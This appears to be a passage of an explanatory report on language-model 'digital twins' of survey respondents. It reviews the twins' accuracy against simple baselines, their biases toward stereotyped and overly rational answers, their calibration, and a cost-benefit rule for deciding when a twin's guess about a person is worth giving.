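*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that interpreting an accuracy figure for individuals requires comparing it with simpler predictors. The table lists five baselines and their scores in two of the studies.

| Baseline | What it draws on | Exact matches, Park and colleagues | 1 − deviation ÷ range, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | The list of options | 35% | 0.629 |
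| Commonest answer | Other people's answers to the same question | 59.3% | – |
| No personal information | The model's default answer | – | 0.734 |
| Demographics only | Age, sex, race, party and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Statistical model | The person's other answers, and other people's answers to the same question | 72.6% | – |

The two columns use different questions and formulas, so readers should compare scores only within a column. The score from random answers is the effective bottom of the scale. Guessing the most common answer to each question gives the score a predictor can reach while treating everyone alike, and on this survey the demographic baseline barely improves on it. A builder can take the most common answers from a public survey before collecting any data. Park and colleagues did this with the 2022 General Social Survey and got 56.3% right on the 132 questions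 it shared with their survey.

For the baseline with no personal information, the researcher runs the same model with an empty profile to see which answers come from the model's defaults. The researcher can then check a single twin by looking only at the questions where the record changed the model's answer. In Park and colleagues' test, twins built from interviews, surveys or both matched the person in 62% to 67% of those cases, while the default answer would have been right in at most 25%.

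Correlations need this baseline too. Peng and colleagues found that predictions made from empty profiles correlated 0.08 with people's answers, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the version. A researcher could easily have mistaken this correlation for knowledge of the person.

Statistical models are the hardest baseline for a twin to beat. Park and colleagues used a method that combines many small decision trees, and trained it on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. When trained on only 200 participants, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins. If a builder can put a question to 200 other people and has survey answers from everyone, this cheaper method may do as well as a twin. But it cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet, and predicting those answers is the main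 reason to build a twin.

For a fair comparison, a baseline must not learn from the answers it will be tested on. Chen and colleagues fitted their baselines on half of the survey respondents and tested them on people from the other half. One baseline predicted the most common answer among people with the same demographics, using a broader group when there were too few matches. The researchers also tested four language models that received only demographic profiles, and none beat the best baseline. To check how much of the difference could be chance, they repeatedly resampled the test answers and scored the model and the baseline on the same sample each time.

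Chance can greatly affect the score when a test covers only one source person. If Ana's twin predicts her answers correctly 70% of the time, its score on 40 independent test questions will typically fall within about 14 points of 70%. With 150 questions, the margin is still about 7 points. A short test therefore cannot reliably distinguish a good twin of Ana from a demographic profile that is right 60% of the time. The twin's builder has to rely partly on results for many other twins made the same way.

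### Familiar surveys and new questions

The General Social Survey has run since 1972, and researchers have published a great deal about how different groups answer it. A language model has probably seen some of this material in training. Even if it never saw a participant's own answers, knowing how churchgoers or union members usually respond helps it guess them. It has much less published evidence to draw on for a new question, such as one about driverless buses.

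Chen and colleagues restricted their American data to surveys from 2016 onwards, but note that this only partially reduces the risk that models saw the material in training. Even if the answers are new, many of the questions, and the patterns in how people answer them, are decades old.

Published experiments carry the same risk. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option that someone has already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment and none in a newly designed one. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the model's training data included the classic result. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this explanation. Still, anyone who had tested only the classic version would have concluded that the twins reproduce this human tendency.

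A familiar survey can also make the task easier because its questions resemble each other. A person's answers on nine kinds of public spending make their answer on a tenth much easier to predict. Ana's transcript has no answers on topics so closely related to driverless buses, so a twin's success on the tenth spending question is weak evidence of how well it will predict her opinion of the buses.

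New questions are a better test, especially questions about products, proposals or events that appeared after the model's training data ends. Several of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies used previously unpublished material. The researchers have since released the data so that others can test their own twins on it. This makes results easier to compare, but developers may train later models on the data, including the participants' answers. A builder who wants to rule this out will have to ask people new questions.

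## What tests on unseen questions have found

Two large tests of digital twins got different results on how much a record helps. Park and colleagues found that an interview and a set of survey answers made twins much better at predicting the rest of a survey. Peng and colleagues gave their twins a longer list of each person's answers, tested them on new studies, and found almost no gain in accuracy. Park's test questions were much closer to the record than Peng's, which helps explain the difference.

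### Twins on a standard survey

The current (2026) version of the study by Park and colleagues runs its twins on Claude Opus 5.5. On the General Social Survey, twins given only demographic facts matched 60.4% of people's answers. Twins built from interviews matched 69.4%, those built from the person's other survey answers matched 69.3%, and those given both records matched 72.8%. Combining the records closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic baseline and the retest figure of 79.5%. Twins built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves matched 59.7%, no better than demographic facts alone.

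The study is better known for a figure from its first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), which reported that twins replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people replicated their own. That is the twins' accuracy, about 69%, divided by people's own consistency, about 81%.

That version used an older model, GPT-4o, and scored all 177 survey questions, including the 27 that were also in the interview script. In a comparison on 100 participants, twins built from interviews clearly beat twins built from survey and game answers, and the researchers concluded that interviews were the more effective source. In the current results, the two kinds of twins perform equally well. The 27 repeated questions probably account for part of the interview twins' earlier lead.

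Another early result has weakened. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effect sizes in five experiments run on people and those in the same experiments run on twins. After the researchers corrected the effect sizes for one experiment, the correlation for the GPT-4o interview twins fell to 0.68. The Opus twins reach 0.91, but they overstate the effects by a median factor of about five.

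Switching from GPT-4o to Opus raised survey accuracy by about 4 points for every kind of twin, including those that had only demographic facts. It hardly changed how much accuracy the person's record added, so there is little sign that Opus extracts more about the individual from the same transcript. Much of the improvement seems to come from steadier answers, because the two models' scores on this survey are indistinguishable once corrected for variation between runs.

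Richer records also improved predictions of personality. On scales from 1 to 5, demographic twins missed people's trait scores by 0.65 points on average, which is no better than predicting the sample average for everybody. Interview twins missed by 0.57 and twins with both records by 0.47, while people's own scores changed by 0.30 between the two rounds.

In the five games for money, however, the twins did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic twins missed by 0.27 on average, interview twins by 0.28 and twins with both records by 0.29, while predicting the average choice missed by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

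### Questions the interview did not answer

The interviews stated or implied about four survey answers in ten. On the rest, interview twins were still 5 points more accurate than demographic twins. Their lead over all questions was 9 points. If x is their lead on the covered questions, and the 200 participants whose transcripts were labeled are typical of the rest, then

0.414x + 0.586 × 5 = 9, so x ≈ 15.

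The interview therefore helped about three times as much on questions it covered as on questions it did not. Accuracy by subject shows a similar pattern.

| Type of question | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both records | People's retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
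| Self-descriptions | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviours | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

People rarely mentioned the political and moral opinions covered by the survey in their interviews, and the interviews improved predictions of those opinions by only 4 or 5 points. Survey answers improved these predictions more, because they included the person's views on related issues.

Park and colleagues say they do not fully understand why an interview helps with questions it does not answer, but two of their experiments narrow the possibilities. When they deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the full transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, it fell to 68.7%. So the twins depend little on style, and often not on any single passage. A plausible explanation is that even part of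 an interview shows roughly what sort of person is talking, such as someone religious, short of money or on the political left, and that this helps the model predict many of their other answers. Some of the 5 points may also come from relevant passages that the labeling model missed.

For a question like Ana's view of the death penalty, a gain of this size might raise a twin's accuracy from 62% to 67%. That would help a pollster who simulates thousands of people, but the twin would still be wrong about Ana one time in three.

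### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues built their twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Of its 500 questions per person, 279 come from personality tests, 85 measure cognitive abilities, 48 come from experiments on common biases, and 14 are demographic. The rest mostly concern prices and attitudes to money. According to Peng and colleagues, twins in the dataset's first test reached 72% accuracy on withheld questions, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own earlier answers when retested. But that test had no demographic baseline, and it relied on well-known experiments that may have been in the model's training data.

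For the new test, a team of 23 researchers designed 19 studies in their own fields. Topics included hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The team registered 164 outcomes and its main measures of performance in advance, then invited people from the original dataset. The researchers compared the answers of each of the 1,784 people who took part with those of their twin.

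| What the predictions used | Accuracy (1 − deviation ÷ range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model without personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts is small enough to be due to chance. The full record did improve the correlation, so it helped predict who would give higher or lower answers than others. Still, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04).

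Average answers were not very accurate either. For a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. The average of a random sample of n people is typically off by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins' average was about as accurate as a sample of 8 people. Peng and colleagues put the equivalent sample at roughly ten. Asking more people reduces the error of a small sample, but the twins' error is a bias, so simulating more twins will not remove it.

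Correlations were higher for personality, cognitive skills and dealings with technology, and lower for politics and for questions with a socially approved answer. In one study, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation on this item from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

These figures come from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they fine-tuned on the dataset. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to the minimum, which reached a correlation of 0.23.

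### Why the two studies differ

The contrast is partly due to different measures. The 2024 version of the interview study reported correlations of 0.78 for personality and 0.66 for the games, far above 0.20. But Park and colleagues calculated these figures within each person, which is the easier test. In their supplement, correlations across people for the same GPT-4o interview twins average 0.48 for the five personality traits and about 0.09 for the five games. Correlations for survey questions vary widely, with 0.84 for where people place themselves between liberal and conservative, 0.37 for the death penalty, and 0.20 for confidence in banks.

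The demographic baselines also differ. Park and colleagues gave their demographic twins a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Peng and colleagues used 14 facts, which also included education, income, religion and religious attendance, so a longer record had less to add.

The choice of model is a less likely explanation. The record helped GPT-4o about as much as it helped Opus, and Peng and colleagues got similar results from several models, though they did not test Opus 5.5.

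How closely the questions resemble the record probably matters most. The survey twins that Park and colleagues built predicted answers to one questionnaire from other answers to the same questionnaire. The twins in the 19 studies often had to predict things like an opinion about hiring algorithms from personality scores and reasoning tests. When the survey and interview twins were given a task similarly unlike their records, predicting behavior in games for money from opinions and life stories, the records added nothing either.

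A Dutch study supports this explanation. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel whose members answer recurring surveys on subjects such as health, family and politics, as well as one-off surveys on particular topics. They built twins of 500 members from the one-off surveys taken before 2023 and predicted their answers to the recurring surveys in 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information and 50.7% with 34 background facts. Adding a written summary of the person's earlier answers raised this to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to each question raised it to 53.1%.

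In that test, adding years of survey answers on other topics to the background facts raised the twins' score by 2.4 points. The twins did best on questions that most people answer the same way, where there is little need to simulate an individual. They did worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual patterns of answers.

Deng and colleagues went further beyond the record, using interviews about windows to predict homeowners' reactions to advertisements the interviews had not mentioned. Twins built from the interviews predicted these reactions better than twins built from demographics. Follow-up questions produced longer and deeper answers, but twins built from those interviews did no better than twins built from a fixed list of questions. Adding the person's response to one similar task did improve the predictions. Ana's opinion of driverless trains might therefore help her twin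 more than another hour of interviewing her about her childhood.

Deng and colleagues also collected reasons from people and twins, and these often differed. People tended to react quickly and intuitively to an advertisement, particularly to pictures and videos, while the twins' explanations were more deliberate. A twin can make this kind of error even when the record contains the relevant facts.

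A large record can also contain little that a model can use. When Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in a personality questionnaire from someone's Facebook posts, the answers were not consistently better than the models' default answers, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. GPT-4 did much better when the researchers gave it the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, so that model, at least, had trouble inferring personality from the writing. The models tested, which also included Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may read posts better.

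### Generic answers and stereotypes

Wrong guesses tend toward the answers the model gives by default or from demographics alone. In the 19 studies, full-record twins were given 500 of a person's answers, yet their responses differed from that person's by 0.252 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed from the model's default answers by 0.175 and from the answers of demographic twins by 0.132.

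Park and colleagues repeated these comparisons on their own data. Their demographic twins showed the same fault, agreeing with the model's default answer 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Twins with both an interview and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the default answer (64%) or the demographic prediction (69%).

This is good evidence that a rich record can overcome a model's tendency to give the generic answer. But with an interview alone, the twins matched the demographic prediction slightly more often (72% of the time) than they matched the person (69%). Park and colleagues also made the comparison on the General Social Survey, where the record contains many answers to related questions, so it does not show that the same twins would do as well on the 19 new studies. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the interviews are not public.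 Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They collected the data before founding it but revised the paper afterwards.

Suchecki and Florès show how far a model can rely on a profile when it has little else. In their European data, the profile explained 19.2% of the variation in people's real answers, so even a perfect prediction from it would correlate only √0.192, or 0.44, with what individuals said. If nothing but the profile linked Gemini to the person, its correlation of 0.59 with the profile's typical answer would give a correlation with the person of about

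0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26.

The actual figure was 0.28. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 0.24, compared with an actual figure of 0.26. So nearly everything these models got right about individuals can be explained by the profile's information about people of that type.

The models also exaggerated the differences between types of people. The variation linked to profiles in Gemini's answers equaled 61.7% of the variation in people's real answers, and the figure for GPT-5-mini was 46.8%. In people's own answers, profiles accounted for 19.2% of the variation. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again did not restore the missing individual differences. Its answers varied between runs by only 12% of the variation in people's answers that profiles don't explain.

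### Too little variety and too much consistency

In the 19 studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On the General Social Survey, the spread of answers was 70% of the human spread for demographic twins and 87% for twins with both records.

Some of this uniformity comes from making the best guess for each person. If a thousand riders were like Ana, each with a two-thirds chance of opposing driverless buses, the best prediction for each would be opposition. All of the simulated riders would then oppose the buses, compared with about 67% of the real ones. Park and colleagues trained a statistical model on the same survey, and its predictions had 85% of the human spread, close to the figure for the combined record. Demographic twins have much less spread than that, so best guessing cannot explain all of their uniformity.

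People also combine opinions in ways that twins tend to miss. Across political and social questions, the correlation between ideology and answers averaged 0.26 for people, 0.57 for demographic twins, and still 0.38 for twins with both records. For example, someone who calls herself very liberal may support the death penalty, but her twin is less likely to. In the European data, Suchecki and Florès found that people's answers to 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' answers varied along about five.

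When a person departs from their usual side on a question missing from the record, the rest of the record points the twin to the wrong answer and gives no sign of the exception. Fuller records reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. On six measures of how answers vary and fit together, including those above, the combined record closed between 49% and 64% of the gap between demographic twins and people.

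Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and answers reduced all six distortions further. But this requires hundreds of people's answers to the kind of question being predicted, which a builder facing a new question may not have.

### Answers that are too rational

When a question in the 19 studies had a correct answer, the twins tended to get it right whether or not their source people did. They also didn't show two well-known quirks of human choice, the attraction effect (adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular) and the compromise effect (people favour the middle option). Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality. A twin of Ana might explain the safety record of driverless buses accurately even if Ana has never heard of it.

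Park and colleagues worked out which choice in each game would have earned a participant the most money, and found that the twins were closer to that choice than people were on average. This was the only distortion in their comparison that richer records did not reduce. The difference was 0.042 for demographic twins and 0.043 for twins with both records, compared with 0.013 for people playing a second time.

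In the games, the twins seem to have stayed near the model's tendency to split things evenly, which may describe their choices better than "rational" does. In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Partners returned 47% on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and sending everything was the most profitable choice. People sent 68% of their money, while twins with both records sent 52%, which was less profitable. A model with no personal information sent exactly half. It also contributed half in a game about paying into a common fund, where people contributed 74% and the twins 56%.

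The record did help predict the group average in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. People cooperated 64% of the time, demographic twins 98%, and twins with both records 70%. Predictions for individuals did not become more accurate.

### Opinions and groups that twins misrepresent

Some errors favour a particular outlook. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more likely than the people they simulated to say that others are fair and can be trusted, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by targeted advertising. The twins also reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A company that used twins to test how customers will react to an automated service would see a more favourable reaction than the real one.

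Park and colleagues found more mixed results. Twins built from both records expressed somewhat more trust in people than participants did, while twins built from interviews alone expressed less. Neither type leaned clearly towards one political party.

In both studies, twins of people with less education and lower incomes also tended to be less accurate. With Opus, the gap in survey accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points for demographic twins and 2.7 points for twins with both records. People's own retest answers showed a gap of 3.5 points, so some groups may be harder to predict because their answers change more.

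Political moderates were among the easiest people to predict in the 19 studies but among the hardest for interview twins. The results may differ because the studies measured accuracy differently. Guesses near the middle of a scale keep the average error low for moderates, even when the guesses don't match their exact answers.

### Open-ended answers from public figures

All of these tests use fixed options or scales, but most people who talk to a public stand-in expect a reply in sentences. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,500 interviews with 1,000 public figures, such as actors, musicians, athletes and scientists. They used the oldest 80% of each person's interviews as the record and the questions from the most recent 20% as the test. The main comparison covers 100 people and 30,355 questions, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

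Three other language models compared each of GPT-4.1's answers with what the person had actually said and scored it from 1 (contradictory or entirely missing the content) to 5 (very similar). When GPT-4.1 had only the person's name, the three judges' scores averaged 3.27, 2.21 and 2.60. A Wikipedia biography made almost no difference. With the 100 past answers most relevant to each question, the averages rose to 3.52, 2.61 and 2.94. A score of 3 means moderate overlap, so even with a good record, the typical answer shared only part of its content with the real one.

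The judges also checked the answers against a summary of facts from the later interviews. When the prompt gave only a name, between 7% and 20% of answers contradicted those facts, depending on the judge. When it included 1,000 past answers, 6% to 12% did. Contradictions were most common on questions about identity, such as a person's background and roles (roughly 16% to 23%), and least common on questions about motives and values (under 3.5%).

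The low figure for motives is less reassuring than it looks, because this measure catches few inventions about matters the person never discussed. If a twin invents a reason for leaving a band and the later interviews do not mention one, the judge should label the answer neutral, since nothing contradicts it. Some questions in the later interviews are also not new, because interviewers ask public figures many of the same questions for years.

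When Li and colleagues extended some of the tests to all 1,000 people, contradictions became 27% to 40% more frequent. The 900 people they added averaged 437 past answers each, compared with 1,375 for the original 100. Shorter records probably explain part of the increase, but people who give fewer interviews may also be less famous, in which case the model would have learned less about them in training.

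The similarity scores are rough guides to any single answer. When a judge scored two answers one point apart, human reviewers agreed with its choice of the better answer only 46% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% when the gap was two points and 94% when it was three. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of this noise, but a builder should not rely on one score to decide whether a particular reply is faithful.

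Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each of 100 people's interviews. Compared with putting 100 past answers in the same model's prompt, fine-tuning raised the similarity between the personality expressed in the answers and the real person's from 74.8% to 77.8%. But it also raised the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person's life from 13.8% to 16.6%. A larger model might retain more of the facts.

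## Deciding when a guess is good enough to give

The best-informed twins in the study by Park and colleagues matched 72.8% of people's survey answers. Whether a twin that accurate should answer a new question depends on how much a right answer is worth and how much harm a wrong one does. A builder with rough estimates of both can calculate the minimum probability of being right at which the twin should answer.

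### The break-even point

Let a right answer be worth 1 and silence 0, and let a wrong answer cost c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p − c × (1 − p).

Answering is better than silence when this value is above zero, which happens when

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If c is 4, the threshold is 80%, and if c is 9, it is 90%.

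A twin with 72.8% accuracy that answers every question gains an average of 0.728 − 0.272 = +0.456 per question when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1. When c is 4, it averages 0.728 − 4 × 0.272 = −0.36 per question, so it would score higher by answering none. It breaks even when c is 0.728 ÷ 0.272, or about 2.7.

Builders rarely know c exactly, but they can estimate it by asking how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. This twin gives about 2.7 right answers for every wrong one, so a builder who would give up four right answers to avoid a wrong one should not let it answer every question.

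Declining to answer can have a positive or negative value, s. If the builder can ask the source person instead, s is the value of the real answer minus the burden of asking. The twin should then answer only when p > (c + s) ÷ (1 + c). With c at 1, raising s from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. If a gap in the data does harm, s is negative and the threshold falls.

### What a wrong answer costs

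Suppose a transport agency runs a pilot survey on a thousand twins to choose which questions to put to real riders. One wrong answer barely changes the totals, and the survey of real riders will replace the pilot's results. The agency might set c at 0.5, which gives a threshold of 33%. The twin's best guess on a yes-or-no question is always above that threshold, because the likelier of two answers has a probability of at least 50%.

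Now suppose a local newsletter prints the twin's reply under Ana's name. Readers gain little from learning her view of driverless buses. If the reply is wrong, Ana may have to explain herself to former colleagues, and some readers will never see the correction. A c of 4 could easily be too low here. The newsletter gets most of the benefit, but an error would mostly harm Ana, so an editor who considers only the harm to the newsletter will set c too low. Ana can better judge how much an error would harm her.

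An answer at the wrong end of a scale also does more harm than a near miss. A builder can often avoid small errors by having the model give a less specific answer. For example, "Ana would probably be against it" is right whether she would choose "oppose" or "strongly oppose".

Accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. In the study by Park and colleagues, the twins with both records were right on 83.8% of yes-or-no questions but only 63.3% of questions with an ordered scale. With c at 4, answering has an expected value of +0.19 per yes-or-no question and −0.84 per ordered-scale question.

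The threshold applies to predictions of what a person would say now. People repeated only 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks, so a twin that used everyone's earlier answers as predictions would score slightly below zero when c is 4 (0.795 − 4 × 0.205 = −0.025). But a dated report, such as "In her June interview, Ana said she distrusts banks", stays true even if she has since changed her mind.

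### The rule applied to Ana

The chances in this table are illustrative.

| Question | Chance of being right | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she trust banks? | 90% | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Did she vote in the last election? | 95% | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| What does she think of driverless buses? | 67% | +0.34 | −0.65 |
| Does she support the death penalty? | 67% | +0.34 | −0.65 |
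| How did she feel at her father's funeral? | Near 0 | About −1 | About −4 |

The twin should answer the first four questions in a pilot survey where c is 1, but only the first two in a newsletter where c is 4. It should decline the funeral question in both cases, because an invented scene has almost no chance of matching what happened.

The driverless buses and the death penalty have the same chance in the table, but asking Ana about the death penalty would help more, because her answer would probably stay useful for years. Her answer about the buses might be different next month.

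### Answering only the surer cases

An average accuracy of 72.8% can include some answers that are almost certain and others that are little better than a coin toss. Suppose half of a twin's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 55.6% chance. When c is 4, answering every question scores an average of −0.36 per question. If the twin gives only the more certain half of its answers, its accuracy rises to 90% and its average score rises to +0.50 per answer, or +0.25 per question asked, but its coverage falls to half of the questions.

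Even a crude way of choosing questions can help. Of the 150 survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, 80 had ordered scales. Leaving those out reduces coverage to 47% and raises accuracy to about 83.6%. With c at 4, the result improves from −0.36 to about +0.08 per question asked. Accuracy is higher partly because the remaining questions have fewer wrong options, but the rule depends only on the chance of being right.

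A finer selection requires a calibrated probability for each answer. Of the answers to which the model gives an 80% probability, about 80% should be right. If only 60% are, a builder who uses a threshold of 80% will publish twice as many errors as expected.

To be useful for selecting answers, calibrated probabilities must also differ between people and questions in a way that reflects who is likely to give which answer. Suppose that 70% of retired bus drivers oppose driverless buses and the model gives each of them a 70% chance of opposing. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish Ana from the other drivers. With a threshold of 60%, the twin answers for every driver and is wrong about 30% of them, while with a threshold of 80%, it answers for none of them.

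Good calibration across a whole sample can also hide poor calibration for some of its members. Suppose answers with a stated chance of 80% are right 90% of the time for the three-quarters of people with typical views, and 50% of the time for everyone else. Overall, 80% of these answers are right, so the stated chance looks accurate even though it is far too high for people with unusual views. Checking calibration for one person takes many answers. Even 40 of Ana's answers at that level would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

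### Evidence on calibration

Park and colleagues asked their model for the probability of each answer option for 200 participants. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. For example, if the twin gives a 70% chance that Ana opposes driverless buses, the squared difference is 0.09 (0.3²) if she does and 0.49 (0.7²) if she doesn't.

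They then compared each type of twin with a forecast that gives everyone the same probabilities, equal to the share of the sample that chose each option. A skill score of 0 means the twin does no better than this forecast, and 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Twin built from | Miscalibration | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.21 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.0014 | 0.28 |

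All three were well calibrated. If miscalibration is measured as a squared gap, as is usual, even the highest figure means the stated chances were typically off by only about 4 percentage points (√0.0014 ≈ 0.037). The demographic twins were the best calibrated but had almost no skill, like the model that gives every bus driver 70%. Richer records made the probabilities more informative about each person.

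This is encouraging for selective answering, at least on a familiar survey and with a recent, capable model (Claude Opus 5.5). But the figures are averages, so they don't show whether the probabilities are accurate for people with unusual views. A twin could also be well calibrated on this survey but overconfident about driverless buses.

Much smaller models did badly in a test that Schwager, Münker and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026). The test used reactions to reader comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. A model received between 3 and 71 of a user's earlier likes and dislikes and predicted the next one. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two possible outputs, "like" and "dislike". The test covered 13,759 predictions about 783 users.

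To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's past likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
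| 3B model, untuned | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 8B model, untuned | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3B model, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The 3B and 8B models have about three and eight billion adjustable numbers. The untuned 8B model was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its average confidence was about 74%, so with c at 2, a builder who trusted it would expect to gain 0.21 per question. At the model's real accuracy, the builder would lose 0.39 per question.

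The larger untuned model was more accurate than the smaller one but had worse calibration. With a longer history of reactions, its accuracy rose while its confidence fell, so a builder could not have used that confidence to tell when the record was long enough.

Fine-tuning on 3,247 other users nearly removed the calibration error. But the tuned 8B model still had an average confidence of 0.66 when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would let through some wrong answers and withhold some right ones. Schwager and colleagues tested only one family of small models on one kind of yes-or-no decision. This kind of fine-tuning also needs thousands of known answers to the same kind of question.

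*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. The study tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing text. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and position, and predicted their answers to 68 questions about work. The researchers scored the probabilities against each person's real answers, with a larger penalty for probability placed further from the real answer.

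The researchers used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees as a baseline. If 40% of those employees chose 4 on a question, the baseline gave everyone a 40% chance of choosing 4. All 14 models did worse than the baseline, by 6% to 55%. When the researchers rounded each prediction to a single answer, the models did 48% to 105% worse, because this scoring method treats a single answer as a claim of complete certainty.

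Part of this result is explained by the profiles, which contained little information about any one person. A statistical model that used the same eleven facts beat the baseline by only 1%. Most of the models' loss came from getting the overall distribution of answers wrong, and some also exaggerated the differences between people. Park and colleagues' demographic twins, which were based on similarly little information, barely beat their own baseline.

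Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried mixing each model's probabilities with the other employees' frequencies. The best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25% and did about as well as the frequencies alone. If a model gives a 90% chance that Ana opposes driverless buses, and 55% of other riders oppose them, a 20% weight on the model makes the chance 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55% = 62%. The twin would then answer in a pilot survey with c at 1, but not in a newsletter with c at 4. The builder needs other people's answers to the question to make this correction.

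Asking a model the same question many times is a poor way to estimate how likely a person is to give a particular answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked 31 text-writing models each question 20 times for each of 30 people and treated the spread of answers as a forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than forecasts based on how often other people gave each answer, mainly because the models kept repeating themselves. Park and colleagues' interview twins gave the same answer on 96% of questions when run again but matched the person on only 69%, so treating that consistency as confidence would let almost every wrong answer through.

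A builder with enough test answers doesn't have to take the twin's stated confidence at face value. They can sort the answers by confidence and find the level above which at least 80% were right. This can work even if the twin is overconfident, as long as its wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. The cutoff will hold for new questions only if they resemble the test questions.

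### When leaving out uncertain answers distorts a survey

Thresholds reduce the number of wrong answers about individuals, but they can make estimates about groups worse. Suppose an agency simulates 1,000 riders to find out how many oppose driverless buses. The records of 600 riders point clearly to opposition, and 90% of these riders do oppose the buses. The other 400 have mixed records, and 45% of them oppose the buses. In total, 720 riders (540 + 180), or 72%, are opposed. A well-calibrated twin gives each rider in the first group a 90% chance of opposing the buses and each rider in the second a 45% chance.

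| Method | Answers given | Answers that are right | Estimated share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 1,000 | 76% | 60% |
| Only answers with at least an 80% chance | 600 | 90% | 100% |
| Average of the probabilities | – | – | 72% |

The threshold produces the most accurate individual answers but the worst estimate of the share. It removes all the riders with mixed records, who are also the most likely to favour the buses. Using each rider's most likely answer gives a better estimate, but it is still off by 12 points. Averaging the probabilities gives the right share without deciding what any one rider thinks.

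Simulations can also become more accurate about individuals while becoming less accurate about the group. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on three sets of survey answers and one set of social media posts. More information about each person generally made individual predictions more accurate, but sometimes moved the simulated distribution further from the real one. Simulating more than about 50 to 100 people brought little further improvement.

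An agency might try to correct the sample by giving more weight to remaining riders who resemble the missing ones. This works only if riders with the same known characteristics hold similar views whether or not the twin answered for them. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) studies a comparable problem, in which real people don't respond to a survey and researchers use model predictions to help adjust the results.

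In Tigre and Souto's simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 when the chance of responding depended only on known characteristics and at least one of the two statistical models used for the correction was right. When the chance of responding depended on the missing answer itself, the bias was about 0.23, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in at most 0.2% of runs. They did not study twins that decline to answer, but the same problem arises if twins decline more often for people with unusual opinions.

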